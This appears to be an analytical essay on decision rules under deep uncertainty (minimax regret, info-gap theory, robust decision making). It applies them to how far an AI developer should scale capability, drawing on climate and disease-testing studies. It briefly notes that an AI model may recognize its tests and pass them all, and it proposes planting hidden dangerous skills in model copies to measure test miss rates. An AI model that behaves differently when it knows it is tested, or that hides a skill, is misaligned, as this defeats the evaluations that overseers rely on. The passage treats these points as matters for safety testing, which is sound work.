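Minimax regret has an advantage over maximin when a developer must learn from tests of unknown quality. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a person who gives two hypotheses equal odds, such as that the next level is safe and that it is dangerous. The person then sees the results of a test that may be anything from worthless to perfect. Under maximin, they would assume the test is worthless and ignore it. Under minimax regret, one favorable result should raise their belief in safety from 50% to 75%, halfway between the right belief if the test is worthless (50%) and the right belief if it is perfect (100%).

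If the test is even slightly informative, they eventually learn the truth, but slowly. Their error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n), where n is the number of results and C is a constant, while the error of someone who knows how good the test is shrinks exponentially in n. Going from a 1% error to a 0.01% error therefore takes them about four times as many results, compared with twice as many for someone who knows.

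They also have to decide how to interpret every possible set of results before seeing any. If they minimize regret afresh after each set of results, more data doesn't reduce the largest regret at all. A developer therefore has good reason to write down in advance how it will interpret a passed test. However, this analysis assumes that results are independent given the truth, and tests of an AI model can share a flaw. If the AI recognizes all of them as tests, a hundred passes may provide little more evidence than one.

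### Manski on superintelligence

The economist Charles Manski has done much to bring minimax regret into policy analysis. His paper with Jeff Dominitz on superintelligence is about whether AI will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, not about how fast to build superintelligence.

One of Dominitz and Manski's examples is election polling, where often fewer than 2% of people respond. In May 2024, 54.4% of the respondents in their data supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about everyone else, the data showed only that his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. Polling more people with the same response rate would barely narrow that range. Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who don't respond have the same views as similar people who do. Dominitz and Manski find that machine-learning researchers usually make the same kind of assumption.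 In the May 2026 version of the paper, they see no sign that the current approach to AI will do better than people at finding credible assumptions.

They recommend working with a realistic list of possibilities, because a list that is too short implies unjustified certainty and one that is too long discards good information. They don't claim that expected value, maximin or minimax regret is the most intelligent rule, and they recommend no pace for AI development. They also leave open whether a future AI will find a better way of deciding under uncertainty than any people can now imagine.

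Under minimax regret, advice about which thresholds are possible can change the developer's choice at both ends of the range. At L = 4, a developer that rules out thresholds of 8.5 and 9.5 should take two steps instead of three, because it has less to lose by stopping. An enthusiast can therefore push the developer upward just by insisting that very high levels might be safe. At L = 100, a pessimist can pull it down from two steps to one by insisting that a threshold of 1.5 is possible.

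### Two studies of climate policy

The most detailed tests of minimax regret come from climate policy. Researchers have dozens of climate models that fit the past reasonably well but disagree about the future, and no agreed way to weight them. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that a planner can choose a policy without accepting one model and rejecting the rest. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) first applied minimax regret to six climate models in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*.

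In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) added disagreement about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. They paired each of the six models with seven rates from 1% to 7%, giving 42 possible worlds. For each world, they calculated the path of emission cuts that minimized the combined cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. They then tested these 42 paths and a policy of no cuts in every world.

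They repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damage. Each time, minimax regret selected a path designed for a 2% discount rate and one of the three models in which emissions cause the most warming. Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine cases, even if the most sensitive model was right. The two exceptions both assumed the highest cost of cutting emissions.

With the middle assumptions, the chosen path loses at most about 0.27% of the discounted value of future world output, compared with the best path for whichever world turns out to be real. With no cuts, the largest loss is 44%. For the same climate model, planning with a 1% discount rate loses at most about 0.5%, and planning with a 7% rate loses at most 5.1%. The loss from cutting too much is therefore fairly small, but it is large enough that the rule doesn't select the lowest discount rate.

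DeCanio and colleagues also recommend the rule as a way to build consensus. People who disagree about how much future generations matter can each see how far a policy falls short by their own standards, and minimax regret picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. An AI executive and a critic could use the rule the same way if they agreed on how to measure the losses.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used a wider range of models. They combined five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of emissions cuts and five estimates of climate damage. They designed a policy for each of the 100 combinations, then tested every policy under all 100.

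The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, while about 80% of the candidate policies do so later. Under this policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all policies and worlds, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much produces four times the average regret and fifteen times the maximum regret of emitting that much too little. The largest regrets occur in worlds where warming permanently slows economic growth.

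Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest expected welfare if all 100 worlds are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they conclude that aversion to regret calls for faster cuts. But at least part of that gap may come from the different lists of policies considered, because they calculated the later policy without restricting it to the 100 candidates. When both rules choose from the same list, minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing expected welfare with equal odds. This is because a policy's average regret is the average of the best possible outcomes, which is the same for every policy, minus the policy's own average outcome. When Rennels and colleagues minimized average regret among the 100 candidates, they also got a policy that reaches zero in 2050, so maximizing expected welfare among those candidates would have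 given the same result.

### From emissions to capability

Some of the reasoning in these climate studies carries over to AI, where a slower climb in capability corresponds to faster emission cuts. AI developers also face deep uncertainty about both models and values. And if crossing the danger threshold causes permanent damage while stopping early mostly causes delay, the larger regret comes from advancing too fast, just as it comes from cutting emissions too slowly in the climate studies.

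But the climate results depend on numbers that AI researchers don't have. Climate physics is well understood, and economists have at least rough estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. Even so, in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) counts both, along with future emissions, among the uncertainties that his 2022 study didn't fully cover. No comparable set of tested models exists for AI catastrophe, so a developer's list of possible worlds would be mostly guesswork, and minimax regret is sensitive to the most extreme worlds on it.

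The benefits may also differ. Cutting emissions too fast reduces output by a limited share, whereas stopping AI too early might forgo cures and growth with no known upper limit, as in the case where level 9 was worth 200 units. Stopping too early could then cause the larger regret, and minimax regret would recommend speed.

The damage in the 2022 study also rises smoothly with temperature, so a slightly wrong policy does only slightly worse than the best one, and a compromise between extremes works well. With a sharp threshold and L = 100, no such compromise exists, because every plan above level 2 has a largest regret of at least 102. A fuller treatment of climate tipping points would be closer to the AI case, but Rennels and colleagues leave that to later work.

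Neither study lets the planner learn. The planner chooses a path at the start and never revises it. An AI developer can stop, test and change course, which could greatly reduce its regret, but it would then have to decide which lost opportunities still count toward it.

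## Info-gap theory: how wrong the estimate can be before a plan fails

In info-gap theory, a developer starts from its single best estimate of the danger threshold and works out how wrong that estimate can be before a plan stops delivering what the developer needs. The method doesn't need a list of possible threshold locations, unlike minimax regret, which depends heavily on the most extreme locations listed. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, created the theory for people who have a model but can't say how far to trust it. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide reliably.

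### An estimate, a model and a requirement

An info-gap analysis has three parts. The first is a model of uncertainty, U(α, ũ), which is the set of values that an unknown quantity u could have if the best estimate, ũ, is wrong by at most α. The sets are nested, so a larger α gives a set that contains all the smaller ones. They usually grow without limit, because nobody knows how large the error could be. The second part is a model of outcomes, R(q, u), which gives the result of plan q for each possible value of u. The third is a requirement, r_c, which is the lowest result that the decision-maker will accept.

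Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, combines the three parts in the robustness function:

α̂(q, r_c) = max { α : min over u in U(α, ũ) of R(q, u) ≥ r_c }.

A plan's robustness is the largest error in the estimate at which the plan still meets the requirement, even if u has the worst value that an error of that size allows. A plan that falls short even when the estimate is right has a robustness of zero. Ben-Haim recommends choosing the plan with the highest robustness and calls this robust satisficing. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough instead of looking for the best.

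In Ben-Haim (2020), *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, the first example is a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an uncertain load. It fails if the bending moment inside it exceeds a critical value. When the load may differ from the expected load by up to the same amount at every point, the robustness is

8 × critical moment / length² − expected load.

Suppose the beam is 4 meters long and fails at 20,000 newton-meters. It can then carry 10,000 newtons per meter. If engineers expect 6,000, the load can exceed their estimate by 4,000 before the beam fails.

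### Robustness in the example

Suppose that the developer's best estimate of the danger threshold is 6, the midpoint of the eight possible locations. If the estimate is wrong by at most α, the threshold lies between 6 − α and 6 + α. A plan of x steps yields x as long as the threshold is above x. Provided that x is enough to meet the requirement, and no more than 6, its robustness is therefore

6 − x.

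All other plans have a robustness of zero. The formula gives these values for two different requirements:

| Plan | Robustness if the developer requires 3 | Robustness if the developer requires 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x = 4 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 5 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 9 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that requires 3 should take three steps, and one that requires 5 should take five. A developer that requires only 2 can stay in the known-safe range, where no error in the estimate can make the plan fail.

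This example shows two general properties that Ben-Haim highlights in his lecture notes. Demanding a better result always reduces robustness, here by one unit for every extra level. A decision-maker that demands exactly the result its model predicts has no robustness. If the developer could stop anywhere on the scale, its estimate would predict the best result just short of 6, where the smallest unfavorable error would be a disaster.

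### The demanded gain sets the pace

The most robust plan in the table is always the smallest one that meets the requirement. The estimate hardly affects the choice. If the estimate were 9 instead of 6, a developer that required 3 would still take three steps, but the plan's robustness would rise from 3 to 6.

If the requirement comes with a deadline, it also sets the pace. In the earlier example, safeguards raised the threshold by s levels a month from a starting level of at least 2.5. Suppose the developer estimates s at 0.5 and wants to reach level 9 within 18 months. The most robust pace is the slowest that meets the deadline, half a level a month. If the threshold starts at 2.5, it has to rise by at least 6.5 levels in 18 months, or 0.36 a month, so the plan can tolerate a true rate up to 28% below the estimate. With a deadline of 36 months, the developer can halve the pace to a quarter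 of a level a month, and the tolerable error more than doubles, to 64%.

The theory provides no way to determine the requirement. In the 2001 paper, Ben-Haim calls it a free parameter and expects people to revise it after they see how much robustness it leaves them. The developer in the example could choose three levels with a margin of 3, four with a margin of 2, or five with a margin of 1, and would have to decide how large a margin is enough.

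Sometimes competitors determine the requirement. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, observes that stockbrokers may advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast about having beaten other brokers. An AI developer that mainly needs to stay ahead of a rival is in a similar position. When the rival speeds up, the developer's requirement rises and its robustness falls, even though nobody has learned anything about the danger threshold.

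### How the size of the catastrophe can drop out

With a requirement of 3, three steps have a robustness of 3 whether L is 4 or 100, because payoffs of 2, −4 and −100 all count equally as failures. Robust satisficing therefore treats stopping one level short the same as causing a catastrophe. In the table, two steps and nine steps both have zero robustness, although two steps never cross the threshold and nine steps cross it at seven of its eight possible locations. When L rises from 4 to 100, the developer drops from three steps to two under both expected value with equal odds and minimax regret, but still takes three under robust satisficing.

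The developer can make the size of the loss affect its choice of plan by including a limit on losses in the requirement. Suppose it requires only that the payoff never fall below −10. At L = 4, every plan meets this requirement wherever the threshold is, so robustness gives no reason to stop before level 9. At L = 100, a plan meets it only by not crossing the threshold, so the plans within the known-safe range are the most robust. But the size of the loss then matters only in whether it is above or below the cutoff. A loss of 9 allows the developer to go to level 9, while a loss of 11 keeps it at level 2 or below.

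The analysis is more sensitive when applied to a probability. The Technion's introduction lists probability distributions among the things people may be unsure of. The two advisers in the earlier example put the risk of the third step at 0.5% and 1.5%. Suppose the developer takes 0.5% as its best estimate and requires an expected payoff of at least 2.2, which stopping at level 2 can't provide. If h is the true probability of crossing, three steps have an expected payoff of 3 − (3 + L)h. At L = 100, this meets the requirement if h is at most 0.78%, so the true risk can be about one and a half times the estimate. At L = 4, h can be as high as 11.4%, or about 23 times the estimate.

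The plan is the same in both cases, but the developer now sees that it tolerates very little error at L = 100. The second adviser's 1.5% is already too high. However, this version needs an estimate of the probability, and such estimates are supposed to be unreliable under deep uncertainty.

### The innovation dilemma

So far, the developer has had only one set of safeguards. Ben-Haim is particularly interested in "innovation dilemmas", choices between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. His examples include new immunization programs, which may have unexpected side effects, and genetically modified seeds.

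Suppose that with established safeguards the best estimate of the danger threshold is 6. With new safeguards it is 8, but people have tested them less, so the developer assumes that the error could be twice as large. At error level α, the threshold could be as low as 6 − α with the established safeguards and 8 − 2α with the new ones. Setting each equal to the required number of levels gives the robustness:

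| Required levels | Established safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

If the developer went by the best estimates alone, it would always choose the new safeguards. Under info-gap theory, it should keep the established ones if it needs three levels and switch if it needs five. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal and explains it with two extreme cases. People whose present situation is fine have no reason to risk something new, while people whose situation is unacceptable have to change. So neither "always try to improve" nor "if it's working, don't fix it" is right in general.

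This means that the more capability an AI developer demands, the stronger the case for relying on the safeguards that people understand least. The robustness column shows that five levels with the new safeguards leave only half the margin of three levels with the established ones. But a developer that treats five levels as a necessity can't use that comparison, because it has already ruled out the three-level plan.

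### Opportuneness

Errors can also be favorable. The danger threshold might be higher than the developer thinks, and Ben-Haim has a second function for this. Let r_w be a result much better than the requirement, which he calls a windfall. The opportuneness function is

β̂(q, r_w) = min { α : max over u in U(α, ũ) of R(q, u) ≥ r_w }.

The opportuneness function gives the smallest error that makes the windfall possible, so a low value is better. If no error could produce the windfall, the value is infinite.

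Suppose the developer wants to gain 8. Going to level 8 can yield that if the threshold is two levels higher than estimated, so this plan has an opportuneness value of 2. Going to level 9 has a value of 3, and every plan below level 8 has an infinite value. A developer that chose by opportuneness would therefore plan to go two levels past its best estimate of the danger threshold.

Ben-Haim doesn't recommend this. He notes that analysts in health and technological safety focus primarily on robustness, and he would use opportuneness to decide between plans with similar robustness. He also says that people can sometimes give up a little robustness for a much better chance of a windfall. That trade isn't possible in the example, because any plan that could yield 8 has no robustness.

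### Two applications with safety limits

Info-gap analysis is easier to apply when a regulator has already set the requirement. Harp and Vesselinov (2011), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, studied a spill modeled on a real site at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where contaminated soil lies above an aquifer that supplies drinking water. The decision is what fraction of the contaminant to remove when it is uncertain how fast the rest will flow into the aquifer. The requirement is that the contaminant's concentration in the water not exceed the legal limit. A plan's robustness is the gap between this limit and the predicted concentration, divided by how strongly errors in the estimated flow affect the concentration.

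Here the requirement limits the harm, and the decision-maker chooses how much protection to put in place. In the AI example, the requirement was a minimum gain, and the developer chose how much danger to accept to achieve it. The same mathematics leads to more caution here than in the AI example.

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, give numbers for a customs inspection. A herd of 250 animals arrives at the border, and officials decide how many to test. The cost of testing rises steeply, from 1,000 units for two animals to 81,000 for ten. If a test finds an infection, officials destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. If an infected animal gets through, the cost is 10 million. The uncertain quantity is the probability that any one animal is infected, and officials require the expected loss to stay below some limit. These are the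 most robust choices for three limits:

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.000207 |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.001479 |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.002163 |

The strictest limit on expected loss leads to the fewest tests. Officials can keep the expected loss under 0.5 million only if infections are very rare, and very rare infections don't justify much testing. A demanding safety requirement thus leads officials to a plan suited to favorable conditions, and the low limit gives no protection if infections turn out to be more common. A developer that demanded both near-zero risk and a large gain could make the same mistake, because it could meet both demands only under optimistic assumptions.

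The differences in robustness can also be small. By the cost formula, testing two animals would stay within a limit of 3 million up to an infection probability of about 0.00144, about 2% lower than for testing ten. Choosing the most robust plan matters little here compared with finding out how common the disease is. Troffaes and Gosling also solved the problem using a probability distribution for the infection rate. With an average rate of 0.0016, they again found that testing ten animals was best, with an expected loss of about 3 million.

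### Sniedovich's objections

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been info-gap theory's most persistent critic. At the end of 2006 he launched a campaign against its use in Australia, where it had become popular among ecologists. His main objection is that the analysis is local. He points out in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that Ben-Haim offers the theory for situations where the best estimate may be badly wrong, yet an analyst using it examines only the area around that estimate.

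In the example, taking three steps has a robustness of 3, which covers thresholds from 3 to 9. If the true threshold is 2.5, which is outside this range, the developer crosses it and loses 100, but this possibility does not affect the choice of plan.

Sniedovich proves that extending the possible values beyond the range that the most robust plan covers, however far, doesn't change the result. If the developer lost its known-safe range, the threshold could also be at 0.5 or 1.5. Under maximin, the developer should then take no steps instead of two. Under info-gap theory with a requirement of 3, it should still take three steps, and the robustness of that plan is still 3.

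His numerical example is an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the best estimates of the assets' values are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% into the first asset and has a robustness of about 7.2. If the estimates are both 20, the most robust plan is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. If the estimates always add up to 30 but the first rises from 10 to 20, the recommended share of the first asset rises from 0% to 100%. An investor who doesn't trust the estimates therefore has no reason to trust the recommended splits or their robustness. Sniedovich puts this more bluntly in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, accusing the theory of violating the maxim "garbage in, garbage out".

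His other objection is that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim presented it as radically different from earlier theories. The proof turns the analysis into a game in which the developer chooses a plan and an error α, and an opponent then chooses any threshold within α of the estimate. The developer scores α if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. With three steps and an α of 3, the developer is sure to score 3. If α is 3.5, the opponent can choose a threshold of 2.5, and the developer scores zero. The best guaranteed score is therefore 3, and maximin applied to this game selects the same plan as info-gap theory.

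*Response to Burgman and Regan* (Sniedovich, 2014) adds that mathematicians have known the robustness function since about 1960 as the radius of stability, the distance a system can move from a given point before it becomes unstable. Sniedovich regards this as a measure of small disturbances, and *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) criticizes using it to handle severe uncertainty.

Troffaes and Gosling independently reached a related result. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is also undominated for a suitable set of probability distributions, meaning that no other option does better under every distribution in the set. Info-gap theory is thus closely connected to the methods that use several sets of probabilities, as well as to Wald's rule.

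### The replies

Ben-Haim answers that maximin and info-gap theory suit people with different information. An analyst using maximin needs a meaningful worst case and tries to make it less bad. When scientists can't put an upper limit on the error, as with long-range climate models, they can still use info-gap theory to work out how large the error can get before a plan fails. He adds that the two methods sometimes lead to different policies.

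Both men are right about the mathematics. A developer that applies maximin to its payoffs should take two steps, while one that applies info-gap theory with a requirement of 3 should take three. The plans differ because the second developer maximizes the error it can tolerate instead of its worst payoff. Sniedovich's proof undermines the claim that the theory is new, but it doesn't show that the theory gives bad advice. The more serious problem in the example is that the developer gets the same score for missing its target by one level as for causing a catastrophe.

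Ben-Haim rejects the objection that info-gap theory is local, arguing that the size of the robustness determines how far confidence extends. The developer can be confident over a wide range if the robustness is large, but only near the estimate if it is small. Analysts have to judge whether a given robustness is large, as they judge many other things.

That judgment is hard to make without information that the developer lacks. In the example, a robustness of 3 covers six of the eight possible locations, and the plan also succeeds if the threshold is at 9.5, but the margin is too small to rule out a crossing because the threshold could be 3.5 levels lower than estimated. The developer knows this only because it has a list of possible locations, which also gives it a worst case and lets it use maximin directly. Without such a list, a real AI developer could conclude from a robustness of 3 that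 its plan tolerates three levels of error, but nobody would know whether the estimate is off by more than that.

Ben-Haim also argues that in many situations, though not all, the most robust plan is the one most likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody can calculate the probability. He cites evidence that foraging animals and participants in financial markets use robust strategies. In both settings, competition would eliminate those whose strategies were unlikely to succeed.

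For a developer with a single set of safeguards, this is correct. Three steps yield at least 3 whenever the threshold is above 3, which includes every case in which a longer plan would succeed, so a longer plan can't be more likely to meet the requirement of at least 3, whatever the probabilities. But this reasoning doesn't use the estimate, so Sniedovich's objection here affects only the size of the reported margin, not the plan.

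The relative size of the errors does affect the choice between the two sets of safeguards. At three levels, the established safeguards had a robustness of 3, against 2.5 for the new ones. If the error for the new ones were one and a half times as large instead of twice as large, their robustness would be about 3.3 and the developer should switch to them. Nobody has the probabilities needed to tell whether the more robust safeguards are also more likely to work. Even a good bet on reaching level 3 can be a bad one overall. With equal odds, three steps succeed seven times out of eight, but the eighth case could bring a loss of 100.

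The ecologist Mark Burgman offered a more modest defense. He had worked with Regan (2005), who reanalyzed a 1987 conservation decision, treating both the probabilities and the values of the outcomes as uncertain. In a 2008 reply that Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), Burgman argued that people eventually have to buy the reserve or build the fence. However they arrived at that plan, they then want to know how wrong the model behind it can be before the plan fails.

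Testing a plan that has already been chosen is a sensible use of info-gap theory. Suppose an AI developer has decided to go to level 5 because it estimates that the threshold is at level 6. The calculation shows that the plan ends in disaster if the threshold is even slightly more than one level below the estimate. This makes the margin explicit, much as a safety buffer in a scaling policy does, and outsiders can ask why one level is enough. But the developer must already have a plan, so this version of the theory doesn't tell it how far to go.

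Sniedovich answered that published ecology studies, including some that Burgman helped write, had used info-gap theory to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, not just to check decisions already made. He later added extracts from a 2013 review in which Keith Hayes and colleagues raised four concerns about these applications: sensitivity to the initial estimate, analysis limited to the area around that estimate, arbitrary choices in the model of errors, and informal use of plausibility in a theory meant to work without it. The comparison of safeguards has all four problems. Its result depends on the estimates of 6 and 8, the range around them, and the assumption that one error is twice as large as the other. The developer could defend that assumption only by saying that it seems plausible.

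Repeating the analysis from several estimates is a partial remedy. If the estimate for the new safeguards is 7 instead of 8, the established ones are more robust at three and four levels, and the two are equal at five. If it is 9.5, the new ones are more robust at all three. A developer that sees this knows it should study the new safeguards before relying on them. Using many starting estimates brings the method closer to robust decision making. Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues compared that approach with info-gap theory for a climate threshold, in a study covered by *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011).

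## Robust decision making: stress-testing plans across many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) starts from the plans and looks for futures in which they fail. Info-gap analysis instead considers values further and further from a single estimate of the danger threshold.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of combat. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged the modelers to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight, and the skeptics wondered what insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes later developed a use for models that can't predict, which is to search for ways a plan could go wrong. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive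 and sometimes dangerous.

### The procedure

People with a stake in the decision first make four lists: the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they can take, the relationships that connect those actions to results, and the measures they will use to judge the results. The relationships are usually expressed as a computer model. Analysts run every plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own combination of values for the uncertainties. They then look for the conditions under which a plan fails, a step known as scenario discovery. Finally, they revise the plan and run it again.

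The revised plans are usually adaptive, meaning that they consist of initial actions, signposts to watch for, and actions to take if a signpost appears. A signpost is an observable event or trend that shows an assumption behind the plan is failing.

An early RAND study used the method to examine whether governments should subsidize clean technology as well as tax carbon. Its model had thirty uncertain parameters, and the analysts kept 1,611 combinations that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Across these combinations, projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. Under the adaptive policies the study tested, the government returned the tax to its starting level in a recession and ended the subsidy once the technology had either taken off or clearly failed. The tax alone did best where climate damage was small and producers adopted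 new technology readily, though only by a small margin. In the other futures, the tax and subsidy together did better. An algorithm then searched for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none.

The study didn't identify a single best policy for all 1,611 futures. RDM analysts call a plan robust if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of futures. One of several ways to measure this is to count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit. Different measures can rank the same plans differently, so the stakeholders have to choose which measure to use.

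Rennels and colleagues tested 100 climate policies in 100 worlds, as RDM analysts do in the simulation step. An RDM study would next examine the worlds where the chosen policy has its largest regrets, such as those in which warming permanently slows growth. Analysts would then look for an early sign of such a world and a response to it.

### Testing before each step

So far, the developer in the example has chosen a stopping point in advance. Now suppose it follows an adaptive plan in which, from level 2, it tests its model before each further step, takes the step if there is no alarm, and stops permanently if there is one. The test gives no false alarms. Only the test just before the crossing can detect the threshold, and it misses with probability m.

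If the threshold is at 9.5, the developer reaches level 9. Each of the other seven locations lies just above some level k, from 2 to 8. With probability 1 − m, the test detects the threshold and the developer keeps k. Otherwise it crosses the threshold and receives −L. With equal odds over the eight locations, the plan's expected value is

[9 + (1 − m)(2 + 3 + … + 8) − 7mL]/8 = [44 − 7m(5 + L)]/8.

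Stopping at 2 yields 2, so the adaptive plan is better if 44 − 7m(5 + L) is more than 16, which means

m < 4/(5 + L).

The test can miss up to 44% of the time at L = 4, but only 3.8% of the time at L = 100. A perfect test raises the expected value to 5.5 in both cases, from 2.125 at L = 4 and 2 at L = 100 under the best plan without a test.

Developers can measure a miss rate more easily than the probability of crossing the threshold. They can train copies of a model to have a dangerous skill and hide it, then check whether the test finds it. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3.8%, the test would have to find the skill in 78 such models in a row. At L = 4, six in a row would be enough. Earlier, the third step at L = 100 required about 300 safe repetitions of a step that a developer can take only once. But 78 successes are convincing only if the planted skills are as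 hard to find as real ones.

Ignored alarms count as misses too. Suppose the test is perfect, but executives override one alarm in 25. The effective miss rate is then 4%, and at L = 100 the developer would do better to stay at level 2.

False alarms do less direct harm. If each test has a 20% chance of a false alarm, the expected value with perfect detection falls from 5.5 to 3.9, because the developer often stops too early. The highest acceptable miss rate at L = 100 barely changes, at 3.7%. But *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. A developer that has already stopped for several false alarms is more likely to override a real one.

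### Finding the conditions for failure

The miss-rate formula relies on equal odds, which RDM analysts try not to assume at the start. They would simulate the plan in many futures. Suppose they combine the eight threshold locations with five miss rates (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%) and the two losses, which gives 80 futures. In each future, they average the payoff over the test's successes and misses. They count the plan as failing if this average is below zero, the payoff for never leaving level 0. The adaptive plan fails in 26 of the 80 futures.

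With two or three uncertainties, someone could find the pattern in these failures by eye. With thirty, analysts often use PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every future. It tries removing a thin slice from either end of each uncertainty's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats. It is "patient" because it normally removes only a few percent of the futures at a time, so one poor cut does little damage. In this small example, each cut has to remove a whole value:

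| Futures left in the box | Number | Failures | Share of the box that fails | Share of all failures in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 26 | 33% | 100% |
| L = 100 | 40 | 25 | 63% | 96% |
| and miss rate of 5% or more | 32 | 25 | 78% | 96% |
| and threshold below 9 | 28 | 25 | 89% | 96% |
| and miss rate of 10% or more | 21 | 21 | 100% | 81% |

Analysts call the fourth column density and the last one coverage. A good box has high density, high coverage and a short description, and people have to decide how to trade these off. The fourth row is a reasonable choice here. It shows that the plan usually fails when a threshold is within reach, the test misses at least one threshold in twenty, and crossing a threshold causes a loss of 100.

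The threshold's exact location hardly appears in this description, so a developer with this plan would gain more from learning how often its test fails than from narrowing down where the threshold lies.

### Revising the plan

One revision is to set a ceiling, a level at which the developer stops even without an alarm. Suppose the developer is at level x and the remaining locations are equally likely. The next step then crosses the threshold with probability h = 1/(10 − x). A tested step adds one unit with probability 1 − h and loses x + L with probability hm, so it is worth taking if

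m < (1 − h)/[h(x + L)] = (9 − x)/(x + L).

At L = 100, the limit is 6.9% for the step from level 2 and only 0.9% for the step from level 8. Higher steps need better tests, because fewer possible locations remain and less is left to gain. These are the expected values of four plans at L = 100, again with equal odds:

| Plan | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 3% | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
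| Stop at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test, ceiling at 3 | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| Test, ceiling at 6 | 4.23 | 3.20 | 2.16 | −0.43 |
| Test, ceiling at 9 | 4.58 | 2.74 | 0.91 | −3.69 |

Each of the four plans is best at one of the miss rates. A developer that had to choose now and wanted to minimize its largest regret across these four columns would set the ceiling at 3. It could instead use the measured miss rate as a signpost, staying at 2 while the rate is 10% and raising the ceiling to 3, 6 and then 9 as its tests improve. This adaptive plan matches the best row in every column, provided the developer measures the rate correctly.

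The analysts could also revise the plan by adding a second test. If two tests each miss 15% of thresholds and their misses are independent, both will miss about 2% of thresholds. If the tests share a flaw, both could miss as many as 15%. The analysts would therefore add the correlation between misses to the list of uncertainties and run the simulations again.

RDM analysts often bring in probabilities at the end, to show what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan. Suppose L is 100 and the miss rate is 5%. Let p be the probability that the threshold is at one of the four lowest locations rather than the four highest, with the locations in each group equally likely. Testing with a ceiling of 9 then beats stopping at 2 only if p is below 29%. Advisers who put p at 40% and 80% can agree to reject that plan without settling their disagreement, but advisers at 20% and 60% would prefer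 different plans. Better tests can produce agreement where further argument about the threshold might not. If the miss rate falls to 2%, the cutoff rises to 87%, and all four advisers should prefer testing to stopping at 2.

Lempert and his colleagues call this "agree on decisions", in contrast to "agree on assumptions", where people first settle the probabilities and then calculate the best plan. Agreeing on decisions suits a government that must act on the advice of both an AI executive and a critic. But people who agree on p may still choose different plans if they disagree about L.

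### RDM and info-gap theory on the same problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both info-gap theory and robust decision making (RDM) to the question of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions when the climate may have a threshold that nobody can locate. Hall had used and promoted info-gap theory, and Lempert had helped create RDM.

The study used a modified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change, in which the North Atlantic's ocean circulation can collapse, at great economic cost, if atmospheric carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level. The planner may learn about this threshold over time. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, the study compared four emission strategies across 2,662 futures, which combined values of four uncertain quantities.

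The two methods led Hall and colleagues to similar but not identical recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as a set of possible futures, and both favor strategies whose results don't depend much on which future occurs. The study found that the methods differ in the order of their analysis, their treatment of losses and gains, and their use of imprecise probabilities.

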